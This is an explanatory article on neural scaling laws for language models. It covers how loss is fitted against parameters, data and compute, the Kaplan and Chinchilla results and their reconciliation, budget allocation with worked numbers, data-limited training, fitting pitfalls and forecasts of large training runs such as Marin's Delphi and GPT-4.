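# Neural scaling laws and the predictability and planning of AI research

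## What scaling laws are and what they might make predictable

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers find one by training a series of small models, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. If larger models follow the same curve, researchers can use it to predict their error before training them. The best-known laws describe language models. People have also drawn much broader conclusions from them, including when AI will be able to do particular kinds of work.

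### Loss and the inputs to training

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. Suppose the text is "The museum opens at nine". After "The museum", the model gives "opens" a probability of 0.25, then it gives "at" 0.5 and "nine" 0.1. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average is 1.46 nats per token, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

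Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Chang's university lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, give both formulas. Here the perplexity is 4.3, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

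The inputs are the number of parameters, N, the number of training tokens, D, and the training compute, C, which counts arithmetic operations (FLOP). N and D largely determine C. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that most later work builds on, estimated that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

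### Power laws and the floor under them

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss and compute the simplest version is

L = (C₀ / C)^α

where C₀ and α are numbers that the researcher fits to the measurements. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log C₀ − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why scaling plots use logarithmic axes, and why extending one feels as easy as laying down a ruler. Equal ratios of compute buy equal ratios of loss. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, whether the budget goes from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP or from 10²³ to 10²⁴. The second 11% costs ten times as much as the first.

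The line cannot stay straight for ever. Nobody who has read only "The museum opens at" can know whether the next word is "nine" or "ten", and a perfect model would still pay for that uncertainty. Most later formulas therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss L₀:

L = L₀ + A / C^α

Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, an account of three theory papers from MIT, explains the constant L₀ by splitting the loss into two parts. One part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The other is L₀, the entropy of the text, which no model can remove. Because of L₀, the loss curve flattens on logarithmic axes, and it becomes straight only after L₀ is subtracted. When the loss is far above L₀, the bend is nearly invisible, so a fit to small models may give little information about the value of L₀.

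The choice of formula changes how steep the diminishing returns look. Under the plain law with α = 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. In Liu's theory, which agrees well with later measurements, the reducible part of the loss (its distance from the floor) falls as the one-sixth power of compute, so halving that distance takes only 64 times as much. Both formulas can fit many of the same runs. Kaplan and colleagues, whose fits had no floor, suggested that distance from a floor might be the more meaningful measure, because a small decrease in it could mean a significant gain in quality.

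### From learning curves to Kaplan

The method predates large language models. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used it in *Learning Curves* (1993) to avoid training poor classifiers on a whole database. They modelled the test error as a constant plus a power-law term that shrinks with the number of training examples, and the training error as the same constant minus a matching term. The sum of the two errors is then constant and their difference is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a few medium-sized runs are enough to fit all the parameters. They used the method to help decide whether to spend three weeks training a new network for reading handwritten digits on all 60,000 examples, after it had looked better than the old one on 12,000. The extrapolated error was less than half that of the old network. They ran the full training, and the measured error agreed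 well with the prediction.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did the same for modern deep learning at Baidu, using about fifty years' worth of processor time. They found power laws in all four areas they tested, which were machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Existing theory had mostly predicted that error would fall as the data to the power −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35, with language among the slowest. More surprisingly, a better architecture lowered the whole curve without changing its slope. Two quite different families of word-level language model, for example, had almost exactly the same exponent, about −0.066. The paper also describes where the power law stops holding. With too little data a model does no better than guessing,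 and with enough data its error should level off at an irreducible minimum, although none of the real applications had reached that point.

These curves came from varying the amount of data and searching for the best model at each data size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined data and model size in one formula for error, with a separate power-law term for each and a constant for the error floor. They fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error for all the larger combinations. The predictions had an average relative error of 4.5% on ImageNet, a standard image collection, and 0.5% on a collection of Wikipedia text. The largest of these models had 41 million parameters.

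Kaplan and colleagues applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and covered a far wider range. The last two columns of the table follow from their exponents by arithmetic.

| Input | Range covered | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | 0.076 | 16% lower | about 9,000 times |
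| Tokens | 22 million to 23 billion | 0.095 | 20% lower | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, well allocated | eight orders of magnitude | 0.050 | 11% lower | about 1 million times |

Each row applies when the other inputs are not limiting the model's performance. The shape of the network hardly mattered within wide limits, and varying the ratio of width to depth fortyfold changed the loss only slightly. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, stayed a roughly constant amount above loss on the training distribution as both fell, which is modest evidence that the curve describes more than one dataset.

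The same paper recommended using most additional compute for larger models and little for more data. With enough compute, following this recommendation would make its scaling laws contradict each other, because the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss possible with that amount of data. Kaplan's team estimated that this would happen near 10²⁴ FLOP, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, at a loss of about 1.7 nats, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier. GPT-4 was trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well past that estimate. By then, a 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after its model, had corrected the recommendation by giving a larger share of additional compute to training on more data.

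### What theory offers

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) give an intuitive account of why power laws appear. They assume that realistic data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, far fewer than the raw input has. With more parameters or data, a model can divide this surface into smaller pieces and make a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of the pieces requires 2^d times as many, so the scaling exponent is proportional to 1/d, and loss falls more slowly when d is larger. In experiments where the researchers controlled d by using one network to generate data for another, the exponents closely matched 4/d. The relation was less clear on standard image datasets.

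Rival explanations of scaling laws differ on what would change the slope, which a forecaster would like to know. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model. They derive the exponent for limited data from how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. Their prediction matched models they had trained on two small text collections. Liu instead traces the exponents to the architecture and to the way a model turns its scores into probabilities, and holds that the detailed statistics of the data matter little.

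The older experiments fit the first view better, since Bahri and colleagues changed the slope by adding noise to images, while Hestness and colleagues failed to change it with new architectures. But the language models that Hestness and colleagues tested were all trained on cross-entropy, one of the causes Liu proposes, so the results can't settle which view is right. The laws remain empirical, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that without a theory it is difficult to tell in what circumstances they can be trusted.

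### From a curve to a decision

Getting from a fitted curve to something a company or a government can act on takes four inferences.

1. From compute to loss: a run of a given size, on given data, will reach a given loss.
2. From loss to abilities: a model with that loss will be able to write a working program, say, or give sound medical advice.
3. From compute to calendar dates: someone will have the chips, the money and the methods for such a run by a particular year.
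4. From forecast to decision: the prediction is good enough to justify a budget, a choice between research projects or a safety rule.

Almost all the evidence above concerns the first of these. On the second, Kaplan's team warned that a smooth fall in loss may hide abrupt changes in what models can do, just as the smooth growth of an economy doesn't reveal the specific technologies behind it. Liu calls low loss necessary for good performance but possibly not sufficient, and suggests that of two models with equal loss, the wider may be better at recalling facts and the deeper at reasoning.

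Small errors also grow as they pass along the chain. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, it is easy to predict from compute, but it is hard to predict when a given loss will be reached. Kaplan and colleagues reported two compute exponents, 0.050 for well-allocated compute and 0.057 for their unadjusted runs. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the two give losses within 2% of each other. But halving the loss takes about 1,050,000 times as much compute with the first exponent and 190,000 times with the second, a difference of more than a factor of five. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites an estimate that training compute has grown fourfold a year. At that rate, the difference amounts to about fifteen months of growth.

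Forecasts of the form "if we spend X, the loss will be Y" are conditional. A laboratory can test one by spending X, and if nobody does, it remains untested. The condition covers more than money. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a pretrained model's fidelity to its data also depends, among other things, on how well signals travel through the network numerically and how much noise the optimiser has to work against. A run that goes wrong in such ways can miss the curve without refuting it. "By 2028 models will do Z" is an unconditional forecast. It depends on the first three inferences all holding, and on assumptions about investment, chip supply and new methods that no scaling experiment measures.

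Predicting results is also different from directing research, though the Bell Laboratories team did both when it used its forecast to decide what to do with three weeks of computing. Hestness and colleagues used their curves to find faults. When their language models' errors began to exceed the predicted values on larger datasets, they retuned the models, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Both teams already had candidate methods to evaluate. Curves fitted to existing methods do not identify new ones, and they can mislead researchers about which candidate to keep if two curves cross, as Cortes and colleagues illustrated on their second page.

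### The strong claim and the sceptical one

The strong claim is that scaling laws turned AI research into something closer to engineering. Hestness and colleagues made an early version of this claim, writing that progress through new architectures often depends on "unreliable epiphany", while larger datasets and more computation are a lower-risk complement that researchers may have more control over. Wolfe argues in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the laws give people the confidence to keep investing because they predict the results of larger, more expensive runs. Wolfe also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that with a large dataset and a very big network "success is guaranteed". According to Forethought, both Sutskever and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the Kaplan paper who now heads Anthropic, have said that the discovery of these laws led them to the current strategy of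 rapidly increasing model size.

Sceptics answer that the laws predict test loss, which few users care about. The newsletter Interconnects describes a scaling law as simply a regression of test loss on computing resources. *The Scaling Paradox* disputes that the curves are good news even when judged by loss alone. It calls them proof of "poor but predictable scaling", since computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the computation required grew as the twentieth power of the accuracy they wanted. But it also argues that the enthusiasts were not foolish, because in 2020 there was enormous room to spend more, and a model's practical and financial value may rise much faster than its loss falls.

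## Fitting a law and dividing a compute budget

A laboratory can estimate its compute budget for a training run from how many chips it will have and for how long. It must then decide how to divide that compute between model size and training text. A larger model learns more from each token but needs more compute to process it, so the same budget covers less text. With a scaling law that has separate terms for parameters and tokens, the laboratory can calculate the best split using simple calculus. OpenAI did this in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, and they got different answers. Between those dates, several companies built very large models that had too many parameters for their compute budgets.

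### The standard law and its optimum

Most researchers now use the formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper from DeepMind's Chinchilla project:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. Researchers fit all five constants to measured runs. Adding the terms assumes that the two limits do not interact, so a given increase in data lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount.

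The budget enters through the cost rule C ≈ 6ND. Replacing D with C/6N leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A / N^α + B (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the size term shrinks and the data term grows, because each extra parameter uses up compute that could have paid for tokens. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which is where

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

With equal exponents, this means that the two shortages cost the same amount of loss. A model that loses much more to one than to the other has the wrong shape for its budget. Solving for N and D gives

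N = G (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents a and b add up to one. If α and β are equal, both are one half, and ten times the compute should go to 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Putting the optimal N and D back into the law gives the return on compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

This exponent is smaller than either α or β, since the compute has to reduce both shortages at once.

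### Three ways to find the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent a by three methods. In one, they trained models of each size for four different durations, plotted loss against compute throughout every run, and noted which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. A line fitted to those models gave a = 0.50.

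Another method, called IsoFLOP because every run in a group costs the same, is the easiest to picture:

1. Fix a training budget. The team used nine, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
2. Train models of many sizes on that budget, giving each one C/6N tokens. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with one billion parameters gets 500 billion tokens and a model with ten billion gets 50 billion.
3. Match the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the size of the updates as training goes on, to the length of each run.
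4. Plot final loss against the logarithm of model size. The smallest models do badly because they are too small and the largest because they have seen too little text, so the points form a valley. Fit a parabola and read off the size at the bottom.
5. Repeat for the other budgets, then draw a straight line through the nine best sizes on logarithmic axes. Its slope is a, which came out at 0.49.
6. Extend the line to the budget of interest.

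The target budget was the compute used to train Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters. It was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about 190 times the largest budget in the IsoFLOP experiment.

The remaining method fits the five constants of the law directly to the final losses of all the runs and calculates the optimum from them. It gave a = 0.46. For Gopher's budget, the three methods gave optimal model sizes of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The direct fit has an advantage for forecasting because it also predicts the loss of runs that are not optimal, but it turned out to be the only one of the three with a mistake in it.

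### A worked budget

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the DeepMind runs from a figure in the paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five outliers with very little data for their size and fitted the law again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a budget of 10²³ FLOP, ND is 10²³/6, or 1.67 × 10²². The exponent a is 0.3658/0.7136, or 0.5126, and G is 0.1196. The optimal model therefore has 29.4 billion parameters, slightly more than the 25-billion-parameter model of the Delphi scaling project. Dividing ND by the parameter count gives 566 billion training tokens. The model's limited size adds 0.110 nats to the loss and its limited data adds 0.105, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.110 + 0.105 = 2.032.

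| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 29.4 billion | 566 billion | 19 | 2.032 | 0.215 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 95.9 billion | 1.74 trillion | 18 | 1.960 | 0.143 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 312 billion | 5.34 trillion | 17 | 1.912 | 0.095 |

The exponent αβ/(α+β) is 0.178, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss takes about 49 times the compute. The total loss falls much less, by 3.6% with the first tenfold increase and 2.4% with the second, compared with a constant 11% under Kaplan's law, which has no floor. These losses apply to DeepMind's text and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and are not directly comparable with another company's.

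Loss changes slowly near the optimal split between parameters and tokens, so moderate errors in dividing a compute budget do little harm. With the constants that DeepMind originally fitted, the same 10²³ FLOP would train a model nearly 40% smaller, with 18 billion parameters, on 920 billion tokens. The corrected law predicts a loss of 2.035 for that model instead of 2.032, a difference equivalent to wasting about 8% of the compute. The error that the industry made between 2020 and 2022 was too large for this to apply.

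### Kaplan's advice and Chinchilla's correction

Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27. They recommended stopping training well before the loss levelled off. Hoffmann and colleagues restate the advice as using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as many tokens. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponents multiply the model size by about 155 and the number of tokens by 6.5, while equal scaling multiplies both by 32.

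Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher on the same number of tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model was trained on only 270 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at between one and two tokens per parameter, compared with the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20. Under the re-fitted law, Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 nats to its loss, and its limited data added 0.13. A run with a better balance of model size and data could have reached the same loss with about half the compute.

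To test their answer, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same compute budget. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Gopher had scored 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. It also matched or beat Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. The comparison was imperfect because the team had also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), the tokeniser and the mixture of text, and it had only these two comparable runs at large scale. But the gain was large and appeared on almost every test, and Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter of the compute to run.

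This was an error of planning more than of prediction. The models that followed Kaplan's advice did improve as they grew, but GPT-3's results could not show that a smaller model trained on more text would have been better, because that required a run that divided the budget differently.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its runs, so a model measured partway through looked worse than one whose schedule ended at that point. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent moved like this:

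| Set-up | Exponent a | Growth in model size per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

The last layer turns a model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out when counting compute, which omitted about 10% of the compute for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. They also used the same warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero, for every model. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the whole ideal training run of some small models, so those models needed extra text just to get past it. The batch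 size, the amount of text used for each update, was also the same for all models, which left the small ones with only a few hundred updates. Each of these faults affects small models most, so each changes the slope of the fitted line rather than only shifting it. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, made little difference.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had excluded the embedding parameters, which store a vector for each word piece, from the model's size. Embedding parameters make up half the total in a model with about ten million other parameters. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla law without embeddings, used it to generate artificial training curves over Kaplan's range of sizes, and fitted a power law to them. The fitted exponent was between 0.74 and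 0.78, although the Chinchilla law implies about 0.5 for large models. The exercise also roughly reproduced Kaplan's shallow relation between loss and compute.

The two explanations attribute different shares of the gap to parameter counting, partly because they explain different numbers. Kaplan's paper reports a raw exponent of 0.88 and one of 0.73 after adjusting for batch size. Porian and colleagues start near the raw figure, and Pearce and Song arrive near the adjusted one. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a newer study, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) find that parameter counting matters little compared with thorough tuning, but they assess whether a usable law appears at all, not how it would divide a large budget.

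### Training past the optimum

"Compute-optimal" accounts only for training compute. Once a model is in use, it needs about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes, and a popular model handles a great many tokens. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on far more text than the formula gives. This is called over-training, and it is unrelated to overfitting, where a model memorises its training data.

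Under the re-fitted law, a developer can reach the loss of 2.032 with 14.7 billion parameters instead of 29.4 billion by training on 1.43 trillion tokens, which takes 26% more compute. The smaller model needs half as much compute for each token it serves, so it makes up for the extra training compute after serving about 880 billion tokens. Halving the model again is much less attractive, because reaching the same loss then takes about 10 trillion training tokens and 4.5 times the original compute. Below 4.3 billion parameters, the law predicts that no amount of training text would be enough.

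Kim, Kotha and colleagues report in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* that current practice goes as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. Losses at such ratios are hard to forecast from runs that all use 20 tokens per parameter. In those runs D is always 20N, so both shortage terms are powers of N with nearly the same exponent, and the fit can't separate their contributions to the loss. The fitted law may describe those runs perfectly and still fail for a small model with a huge dataset. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested formulas fitted to runs with a single ratio. At other ratios, the Chinchilla formula had an average R² of 0.78 and Kaplan's had 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A laboratory that plans to over-train should include over-trained models among its small runs.

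### When the text runs out

The law also assumes that developers can always get more text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. By the re-fitted law, four times the compute calls for about twice the tokens. If those trends continue, developers will eventually have to train models on the same text more than once, and D could then mean either the number of tokens the model has seen or the number of different tokens that exist.

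Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law to training on repeated text in 2023. Their version replaces D with an effective amount of data, in which each further pass over the text adds less than the one before. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), they found that a few passes are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, but that the returns fall off sharply after that. This was encouraging for planners because it made the available text go several times further.

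But the 2023 team's formula allows repetition to become useless, never harmful, whereas real models can overfit. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, its loss on new text fell for the first several passes and then rose. They point out that the 2023 team also saw this and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) makes the same criticism. It models the training loss and the gap between training and test loss as separate power laws, one falling and the other rising, so their sum can fall and then rise.

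*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) looks for the missing term by fitting the ordinary Chinchilla law to single-pass runs, then using it to predict the loss of runs with repetition as though every repeated token were new. The gap between predicted and measured loss is the extra loss from repetition. It grows more than proportionally with the ratio of model capacity to unique text, so it is greatest for large models with little data. In the resulting law, a repeated token still reduces the data shortage, but it also adds to an overfitting penalty. A planner who is short of text should therefore worry about making the model too large, a danger absent from the original formula when compute is plentiful.

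The size of the penalty depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues found that their most oversized models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero. With that change, loss fell smoothly as models grew, towards a floor of 3.43 for their 200 million tokens. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the estimated floor to 3.17, compared with a best loss of 3.75 for the standard method. They calculate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match this, but that figure assumes infinitely many infinitely large models and comes from fitting curves to the estimated limits of other curves. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times the data. Their datasets went up to only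 1.6 billion tokens, far fewer than in a frontier run, but the experiment shows that a data-limited law fitted to one training recipe can be too pessimistic about another.

### Signs of a bad fit

A formula reported to four decimal places can look reliable even if the fit behind it was poor. The best-known example is DeepMind's original direct fit, which put the exponent a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the DeepMind team had probably made fewer than 500. The fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the paper's other two methods implied about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained at about that ratio. The DeepMind team traced the problem to its fitting software, which had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting values were so small that the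 software stopped before finding the best fit.

The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Even the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The irreducible loss is just as uncertain. The original estimate was 1.69 and the new one is 1.82, a difference larger than all the reducible loss that the corrected law leaves at 10²⁵ FLOP. Claims about how close models are to the irreducible loss therefore depend heavily on which fit one uses.

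Most published laws are harder to check than this one was. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how the curve was fitted and only 19 shared their analysis code. Most reported no meaningful validation. Only 13 papers reported training any model with more than two billion parameters.

Li and colleagues then fitted many laws, changing one decision at a time. The results changed dramatically when they used a single learning rate for all model sizes instead of the best one for each, and also when they left out the models above 100 million parameters. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum at large budgets fell below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it came out above 22. An experiment that covers only ratios on one side of the expected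 answer can therefore appear to confirm that answer. The starting guess for the curve-fitting program also mattered. With their own models, searching from 4,500 starting points often produced the law furthest from Chinchilla's.

IsoFLOP can also mislead, because under the Chinchilla law the loss curve at a fixed budget is a parabola only near its lowest point. The curve is lopsided if α and β differ, so a parabola fitted over a wide range of sizes can miss the minimum. Czech and colleagues (2026), cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), report systematic biases of this kind. The additive formula may also be wrong. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla form and a rival in which size and data interact predict distant runs about equally well when fitted to a full grid of experiments. When both are fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection of the same runs, the Chinchilla form has about six times the rival's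 error. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the inputs to DeepMind's analysis and found that its main advice held up. The rough rule of scaling size and data together is much safer to rely on than any exact ratio.

Poor tuning can distort a loss curve and make it extrapolate badly. Porian and colleagues found that their loss measurements followed a power law with a floor, and extrapolated well, only after they had tuned the optimiser for each model size. Their law then predicted the loss of a 901-million-parameter model trained with more compute than any run used in the fit.

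Leshem Choshen says of scaling laws that "no one really tested how good they are" (MIT EECS, *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*). Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), from MIT and IBM, ran the broadest test in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 laws. In each family, they hid the largest model, fitted a law to the others and compared its prediction with the hidden model's loss. The best error they typically obtained was about 4%. Part of this error comes from chance, because training the same model from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to 3.5%.

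A chance result from one model can therefore spoil a fit, and adding a larger model sometimes made the prediction worse. Choshen and colleagues consider five models a safe minimum and prefer several small models to one large one. They also advise using measurements from the middle of each run as well as the end, but discarding those from the first 10 billion tokens. For some model families, discarding these early measurements cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Borrowing part of the law from another model family is riskier. This method predicted a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from one-billion-parameter runs with an error below 1%, but for Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT the error was 37% when extrapolating from 8.7 billion parameters and still 15% from 30 billion.

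Choshen and colleagues argue that forecasts with errors of up to 20% can still distinguish between many design choices, because some of those choices change the loss by even more. Dividing or justifying a large budget requires much more accurate forecasts. In the worked example above, raising the compute from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss by 3.6%, so a 4% forecast error could hide the entire benefit of the increase.

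## Predicting a large training run in advance

Choshen and colleagues had to test scaling laws on models that other people had already trained. A laboratory planning its own run can train a series of small models purely to forecast the large one, using the same text, architecture and tuning for all of them. One open project used this method to forecast the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run to within 0.2%. Other runs have gone wrong at larger scales, usually because of a fault that nobody had noticed in smaller models.

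### The procedure

The project is Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang began at Stanford University in 2024 and which the non-profit Open Athena now runs. Will Held and the Marin community released its Delphi suite of models in 2026, together with the recipe and the data behind the forecast. A model card for one of the smaller models, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, outlines the method, which goes roughly like this:

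1. Fix a recipe. It covers the architecture, the mixture of text, the optimiser and a rule for changing each setting with scale. Delphi's recipe turns any compute budget into a complete model configuration.
2. Train small models from the recipe. Delphi's have budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with several model sizes at each budget so that the team can find the best one by the IsoFLOP method.
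3. Fit a curve to the best losses and extend it to the large budget.
4. Check the curve on medium-sized runs that played no part in the fit. Delphi has such runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP.
5. Write down the predicted loss, and the text on which to measure it, before the large run starts.
6. Train the large model from the same recipe and compare.

Delphi's largest model has 25 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 628 billion tokens. Marin reports that the model's final loss came within 0.2% of the registered forecast, which was based on runs with 300 times less compute.

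### Carrying the settings upward

The rule in the first step is the hardest part of the recipe. The learning rate that suits a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and searching for the best value at full size would take too much compute. If the small models are well tuned and the large one is not, its loss will be above the curve. Poorly tuned small models instead make the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

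The best-known solution is maximal update parametrisation, or μP. Each unit in a network adds up signals from all the units in the previous layer. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes every weight by roughly the same amount per step, whatever the layer's width. Many of these changes push in the same direction, so their combined effect is about 16 times as large in a layer 16 times as wide. A learning rate that worked for the narrow network then makes the wide one overshoot. μP cancels this growth by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by 16 and rescaling the initial weights and the output to match. The best base learning rate then stays nearly the same at every width, so researchers can find it on a small model. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed in 2022 that settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters worked for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published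 results of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training.

Larger runs use wider models and also train for longer, which calls for smaller steps. Delphi's rule therefore multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the 628-billion-token run, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

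Another approach is to measure the best settings at several small scales and fit a law to those as well. Marin did this for its newest and largest model, which has 535 billion parameters. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the resulting formula for one of the learning rates:

η = 0.0876 × T^(−0.346) × h^(−0.345) × √B

Here h is the width of the model and B is the number of tokens in each batch. Doubling either the width or the length of training lowers the learning rate by 21%, while quadrupling the batch size doubles it. Under μP, doubling the width would halve the learning rate of the hidden layers. The two rules need not conflict, because Marin's optimiser also holds most weight matrices at a fixed overall size, which changes how they respond to each step. But a laboratory can't use one recipe's rule in another.

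Good transfer also makes it possible to check a forecast during the run. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) finds that under μP the loss curves of models of different sizes can be made to lie on top of each other. This requires keeping the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and the optimiser's timescale (roughly how far back in training the current weights average over) fixed across sizes. An engineer can then compare an unfinished run with the common curve, notice when it drifts away and estimate its final loss. Developers had already been judging runs by their early losses for years, without such a curve to compare against. The Falcon team, for example, chose its final learning rate by continuing whichever run had the lowest loss after the warm-up.

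### GPT-4

OpenAI made the method famous with its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Its researchers fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the largest of these models used no more than about 2 × 10²¹. The researchers measured loss on company code that was not in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results, and the final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

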